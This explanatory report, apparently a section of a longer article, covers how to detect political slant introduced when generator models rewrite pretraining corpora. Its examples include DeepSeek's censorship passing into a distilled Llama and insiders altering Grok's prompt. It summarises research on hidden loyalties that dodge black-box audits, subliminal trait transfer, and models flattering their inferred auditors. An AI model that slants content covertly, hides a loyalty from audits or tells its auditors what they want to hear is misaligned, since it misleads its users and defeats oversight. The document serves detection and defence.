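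Phi-3-mini changed the framing of product reviews far more often than the other models Alessa and colleagues tested. Size alone does not explain this, because a Llama model of similar size behaved like the rest. The difference could come from Phi-3-mini's synthetic pretraining text, but Microsoft and Meta also differed in how they filtered web data and post-trained their models.

### Censorship passed from one model to another

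The clearest sign that a model can pass on political restrictions through the text it generates comes from post-training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it had trained on text generated with its R1 model. Rager, Wendler and colleagues later searched for topics that the original Llama and DeepSeek's version would not discuss freely. On some subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek's version skipped its usual reasoning and gave answers in line with the Communist Party's positions. Because this version was built from the original Llama, DeepSeek's training is the likely source of the behavior.

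This is weaker evidence about pretraining because DeepSeek's examples were questions with answers, and some may have contained the official position or a refusal in plain words. A generator that rephrases a web page about the 1989 Tiananmen protests receives the facts in its input, and might keep them, soften them or refuse to rephrase the page.

A model can also pick up national viewpoints from web pages, without any generator. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state news throughout an ordinary web corpus. If a model trained partly on text from a Chinese generator gives answers favourable to Beijing, the slant may come from the web pages rather than the generator.

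### Unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt

Insiders at xAI have altered Grok's political behaviour with a few lines of text. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change, called it unauthorised and reversed it. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

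Neither incident involved training data, and a company can undo such a change by restoring the old prompt. The May change was easy to notice because users who asked about other things received answers about South Africa. An insider would not need to write any more text than this to alter a rewriting prompt. However, the effects would appear only after months of training, and probably not as off-topic replies.

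### Why released models cannot isolate the cause

Developers usually change the web data, the rewriting and the post-training together between model releases. If a new model scores 0.10 higher than the old one on some scale of political attitudes, post-training could account for the whole difference, or rewriting could have added 0.15 and post-training removed 0.05. The models' answers would be the same in both cases, so an outsider who doesn't know how the models were trained cannot tell which explanation is right.

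The Decoder reports that answers from earlier versions of Grok listed Musk and Trump among the greatest threats to American democracy, and that such statements later became milder or disappeared. A changed prompt, new training data or different post-training could have caused this.

Comparing closely related versions of a model does not always show the effect of rewritten pretraining text. According to SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, the company made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further. The two share all their pretraining text, so a difference between them could reveal an effect of the later training but not of any rewritten text in the shared corpus.

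There seems to be no public record of anyone covertly slanting a corpus by rewriting it. Musk announced his plan, and the known insider changes to Grok were to its prompts. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because outsiders rarely have both the source pages and the rewritten text, and companies' published internal checks mostly measure things other than slant.

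## How a slant could be detected, and at what cost

Unlike most outsiders, a developer who rewrites a corpus has the source pages, the rewrites and the generator. With these, the effort needed to find a slant depends mainly on how many texts have it and on whether the developer knows which subject to examine.

### A heavy slant in a few texts

FinePhrase, the corpus from Niklaus and colleagues, contains 1.35 billion rewritten texts. Suppose the generator treats one politician unfairly, and this affects one text in 10,000, or 135,000 in all. If a reviewer reads *n* texts at random, the chance of seeing none of the affected ones is

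(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If about one text in 10,000 is affected, a random sample of 1,000 texts has about a 90% chance of containing no affected texts. A reviewer would need to sample about 30,000 texts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

The reviewer also has to recognise the slant. A sample of 30,000 texts would contain about three affected ones, and a model judge that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary texts would add about 300 false alarms for someone to sort through. Averaging across the corpus wouldn't reveal the slant either. Even if each affected text had moved by two standard deviations, the corpus average would move by only 0.0002 standard deviations.

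The search becomes easy once the reviewer correctly guesses which politician the slant concerns. If one text in 1,000 mentions him, a tenth of those texts carry the slant, and a reviewer who reads 29 texts that mention him has a 95% chance of seeing at least one slanted text.

### A slight slant in every text

For a small shift in all the rewrites, the developer can score each rewrite and its source and average the differences. Let *δ* be the true average shift and *σ* the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The number of pairs needed is

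*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*²/*δ*² ≈ 7.85 × *σ*²/*δ*²

With *σ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.02, this comes to about 19,600 pairs. If rewrites stay close to their sources, the differences vary less and fewer pairs are needed. For example, if source and rewrite scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9, *σ*² is 0.2 and about 3,900 pairs are enough.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows what to measure. A developer who tests 10,000 subjects separately at the 5% level should expect about 500 false alarms. To keep the risk of at least one false alarm at 5%, the developer has to test each subject at the 0.0005% level. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 4.56, so each subject needs about 3.7 times as many pairs.

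The table estimates the compute needed in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The estimates assume that a pair averages 1,500 tokens and that the judge processes 5,000 tokens a second. For comparison, generating FinePhrase took about 14,700 GPU-hours.

| Subjects tested | Shift to detect | Pairs per subject | Pairs in total | GPU-hours for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
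| 1 | 0.2 | 200 | 200 | Under 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 19,600 | 19,600 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 730 | 7.3 million | 610 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 73,000 | 730 million | 61,000 |

A developer who knows what to measure can therefore find a diffuse slant with little sampling. The last row requires more pairs mostly because there are 10,000 subjects to sample, and the stricter test adds only a factor of 3.7. A developer can reduce the total by screening all the subjects with small samples, then retesting the most suspicious on new texts. If 20 subjects are retested, each needs only 1.9 times the original number of pairs, but the screening may miss some slanted subjects.

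Knowing the direction of the shift in advance would reduce the number of pairs needed by about a fifth. Knowing which scale to use matters more. A generator might describe trade unions as warmly as its sources do but blame them for strikes more often, and a warmth score would not detect this.

### Scoring the stance of sources and rewrites

Benchmark averages do not measure stance. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* measured it in random samples of about 175,000 to 474,000 documents from four pretraining corpora, and found that on average 5.4% of the documents leaned left or right. At that rate, a developer who wanted 19,600 political pairs would have to draw about 360,000 documents at random, or first use a classifier to find political ones.

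The study's largest sample contained 28,456 documents with a political lean. Rewriting them and scoring both versions would be enough to detect an average shift of about 0.017 standard deviations. If the documents were split evenly across the study's eight policy issues, the smallest detectable shift on each issue would be about 0.06 standard deviations.

The main obstacle is inaccurate scoring. The study's classifier recognised 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. This error cancels out if it is the same for sources and rewrites. But if rewriting makes left-leaning articles easier to recognise, the corpus will seem to move left even though no opinion has changed.

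The choice of average also matters. *CLEAR* expressed each change in sentiment as a percentage of the original text's score. The mean change was +629%, but the median was −15% and the average sentiment fell slightly. Dividing by scores close to zero turned small changes in nearly neutral texts into enormous percentages. A developer should use the plain difference between the two scores, and choose that measure before seeing the results.

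Clearer instructions can help a judge notice changed meaning. In Kaliutau's study of planted changes, four judges assessed 80 short passages, first with the original surrounding text and then with that text reworded. They also judged the reworded versions using a checklist for comparing qualifications, frequency, scope and causal claims. The table shows how often they wrongly approved a changed passage.

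| Judge | Original surroundings | Reworded surroundings | Reworded surroundings, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case, DeepSeek approved a reworded passage even though its explanation mentioned a "minor" change from "often" to "always". With the checklist, it rejected the same passage for that reason. The checklist may also make judges too strict, since GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the source only by an added heading.

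These rates apply to changes that Kaliutau chose for their clarity, so they are weak evidence of how often real rewrites go wrong. The method would still help calibrate the judge. A developer could plant known shifts in a sample and measure how many the judge detects before trusting a result of "no slant".

### Rewriting the same sample with other generators

Comparing rewrites with their sources can show that a slant exists but not where it comes from. To find out, the developer can give the same pages and prompt to several unrelated generators. FinePhrase's texts average 360 tokens, so SmolLM2 could rewrite 19,600 pages in about 15 minutes on one processor. Larger generators would take longer.

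If the developer's own generator shifts articles on nuclear power by 0.10 and three others shift them by 0.01, the cause is probably specific to that generator, whether it was an accident of training or deliberate. If all four shift the articles by 0.10, the cause could be the prompt or a tendency the models share, and trying other prompts would help separate the two.

A comparison of rewrites from different generators has to include the source text, because generators that lean the same way will agree with one another. How often generators share a slant is disputed. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from different developers on features of 300 writing systems. The models were right 75% to 82% of the time, and their answers deviated from the facts in nearly the same directions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models and found that answers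 from different model families were more alike than answers from different people.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations exaggerate the models' shared lean. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome. Even unbiased forecasters would have correlated errors by this measure, because they would all err in the same direction when something unlikely happened.

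*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Here too, some of the agreement may come from wrong answers that are easy for anyone to choose. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so comparing generators could become less useful for detecting slant as models improve.

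*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) gave ten models moral dilemmas set in a nuclear apocalypse and found that their gender biases differed and were sometimes opposite. Comparing generators would expose biases like these. But *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that models' opinion biases were mostly positively correlated, and more strongly within a model family. A developer should therefore compare the generator with models from other families.

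### Examining the generator itself

A developer can also test the generator before it rewrites anything, for example by asking for its opinions, but the answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points.

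A rewriting prompt usually has no such asker, so it is unclear which of these answers would predict the rewrites. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation between models' stated opinions and the slant of their rewrites.

Matched tasks are more promising. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request about counterparts on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan. A judge compared the framing of the two answers and rated each for helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent framing and 76.3% for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model, scored 47.4% and 87.6%.

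The researchers use two scores because either alone can mislead. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but helps neither, while one that eagerly argues for whatever the user wants is helpful but uses loaded language for both sides.

The developer could give the generator pairs of pages that argue equally strongly for opposite sides, and measure how much rewriting shifts each page's position. This could reveal unequal treatment that nobody would notice in a single rewrite. The test works only for subjects with a fair counterpart, and even two presidents may deserve different amounts of criticism. It would also miss a slant on any subject the developer did not think to include.

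In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a related study of hidden loyalties, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that monitoring the dataset was more informative than questioning the finished model, though monitoring became less precise as the altered share of the data fell.

### Training small models on both versions

The most direct test is to train one small model on the source pages and another on the rewrites, then compare the attitudes expressed in their outputs. This could also detect a trait that the rewrites pass on through wording alone, which comparing the texts would miss.

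Training a model like those in the FinePhrase experiments, with 1.2 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens, takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is roughly 100 GPU-hours. The test needs several runs because results vary with the random seed. If an attitude score varied by 0.5 points between seeds and the slant moved it by the same amount, the developer would need about 16 runs on each version, or roughly 3,200 GPU-hours in total. This is more than a fifth of the compute used to generate FinePhrase and about 2,000 times the compute needed to score 19,600 pairs.

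Source pages and rewrites also differ in format, length and vocabulary, which could make the two students differ even without a slant. A third student, trained on another generator's rewrites in the same format, would help to separate these causes. Small models answer opinion questions poorly, but the developer can compare the probabilities they assign to approving and critical wordings. A slant could affect a larger model even if the students don't differ, because the transfer of subliminal traits depends heavily on the training set-up.

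Scoring the documents may often be an adequate substitute for training a model on them and measuring its stances. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those of the resulting models across eight policy issues. The finding covers only stances that a classifier can detect in the text, and the study did not test rewritten corpora.

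### Searching without a list of subjects

Some methods look for differences that nobody has specified in advance. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short label such as "mentions of dogs". To compare two sets of texts, they run both through the model and list the features whose frequency differs most between them.

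Their tool checked each text for 61,521 labelled features in one pass. Testing that many features requires a stricter statistical test, but the sample only has to be about 4.2 times as large as for a single feature, so a wide search needs far less text than thousands of separate studies. Using a language model alone to describe the differences cost two to eight times as much and tended to find smaller differences.

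To test whether the tool could find hidden patterns, the researchers added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as conservative economic opinions in academic language, to 990 ordinary ones. The tool found the planted combinations, but whether a language model reading the same texts found them depended on the order of the texts. The planted texts made up 1% of the collection, a hundred times the share in the example of the unfair politician.

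In a rewritten corpus, the longest part of the list of differences would probably be about format, because an FAQ differs from a news article in many obvious ways. Comparing two generators' rewrites in the same format would remove many of these differences. A person would still have to decide which of the remaining ones matter, and a feature can appear in the list only if the reading model represents it and its label describes it correctly.

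### Predicting what data will do to a model

Other methods estimate how data would affect a model without training the model on it. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's internal activity over a dataset, adds this average to the model's activity while it answers questions, and observes how the answers change. With Qwen3 14B, this took about a fifth to a quarter of the processor time of training.

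The method was tested on datasets that carried a hidden preference. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
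| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction correctly in three of four cases but badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but an almost total collapse followed. The researchers tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't know the outcome may choose a less effective strength. The researchers did not test mixtures of biased and ordinary data. If one text in 10,000 carried the preference, it would hardly affect the average.

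Scoring each text separately avoids this dilution. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each training example pushes a model towards a chosen concept, such as malice or flattery. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples made the trait much weaker. A simplified version, which only measures how strongly a text activates the concept inside the model, was about 20 times faster and often worked nearly as well.

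The simplified version took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples. At that speed, scoring all 1.35 billion FinePhrase texts would take about 21,000 hours, but it would examine every affected text, which a sample might miss. The experiments used post-training data, and in the main tests half the examples were bad, so performance on a rare or slight slant is unknown. The developer also has to choose the concept first.

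This kind of scoring could compare a source with its rewrite, as long as the same copy of a model scores both. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains that influence scores depend on the particular copy of the model, so scores from separately trained models are not comparable.

### Records that make covert changes visible

A statistical test can detect a slant, but the developer needs records to identify who or what introduced it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines data provenance as a detailed record of where data came from and how people or software changed it before training. Most of the work it reviews on verifying such changes concerns images, not text.

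*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer should record, including versions of the data and code, software settings, random seeds and the type of processor. The developer signs these records and ties them to a digest of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. An automatic gate checks the records before a file enters training and sets the file aside if evidence is missing. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested how well their proposal works. *Atlas* (2025) describes a similar system that also keeps a log of signed records and traces each file back through earlier steps.

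The most useful record for a rewriting pipeline is a complete history of its prompts, including who made and who approved each change. A hash of the generator's weights shows whether the model that rewrote the text is the one colleagues tested.

The developer should also be able to reproduce any text from its source page, prompt, generator and random seed. This makes the concentrated case much easier to detect. Suppose one text in 10,000 did not come from the recorded process. At FinePhrase's speed, a colleague could regenerate 30,000 randomly chosen texts in about 20 minutes, with a 95% chance of including at least one that doesn't match. No judge has to assess the opinions in the texts, so this check avoids the 300 false alarms. Exact reproduction can fail when processors or software versions differ, so these are worth recording too.

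Reproducing the rewritten texts cannot reveal a slanted prompt, because the prompt would produce the same slant again, so people have to read the prompt itself. Prompts are short, so requiring several people to approve every change would take little time, and it could stop unauthorised changes like those at xAI. The reviewers should also see the results of a paired stance test, because an innocent-looking instruction can favour one side.

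Even honestly kept records have limits. Tan and colleagues point out that a file can pass every integrity check and still contain a model with altered behaviour. Gisler and colleagues, whose fidelity checks missed a trait in faithful paraphrases, suggest combining provenance tracking with direct tests of the generator.

Internal review also offers little protection if a company's leaders want the slant, because the reviewers work for them. Outsiders would then need access to the sources, prompts and rewrites. They already have this access for FinePhrase, because Niklaus and colleagues published the prompts, code and data, and the generator and source corpus are public.
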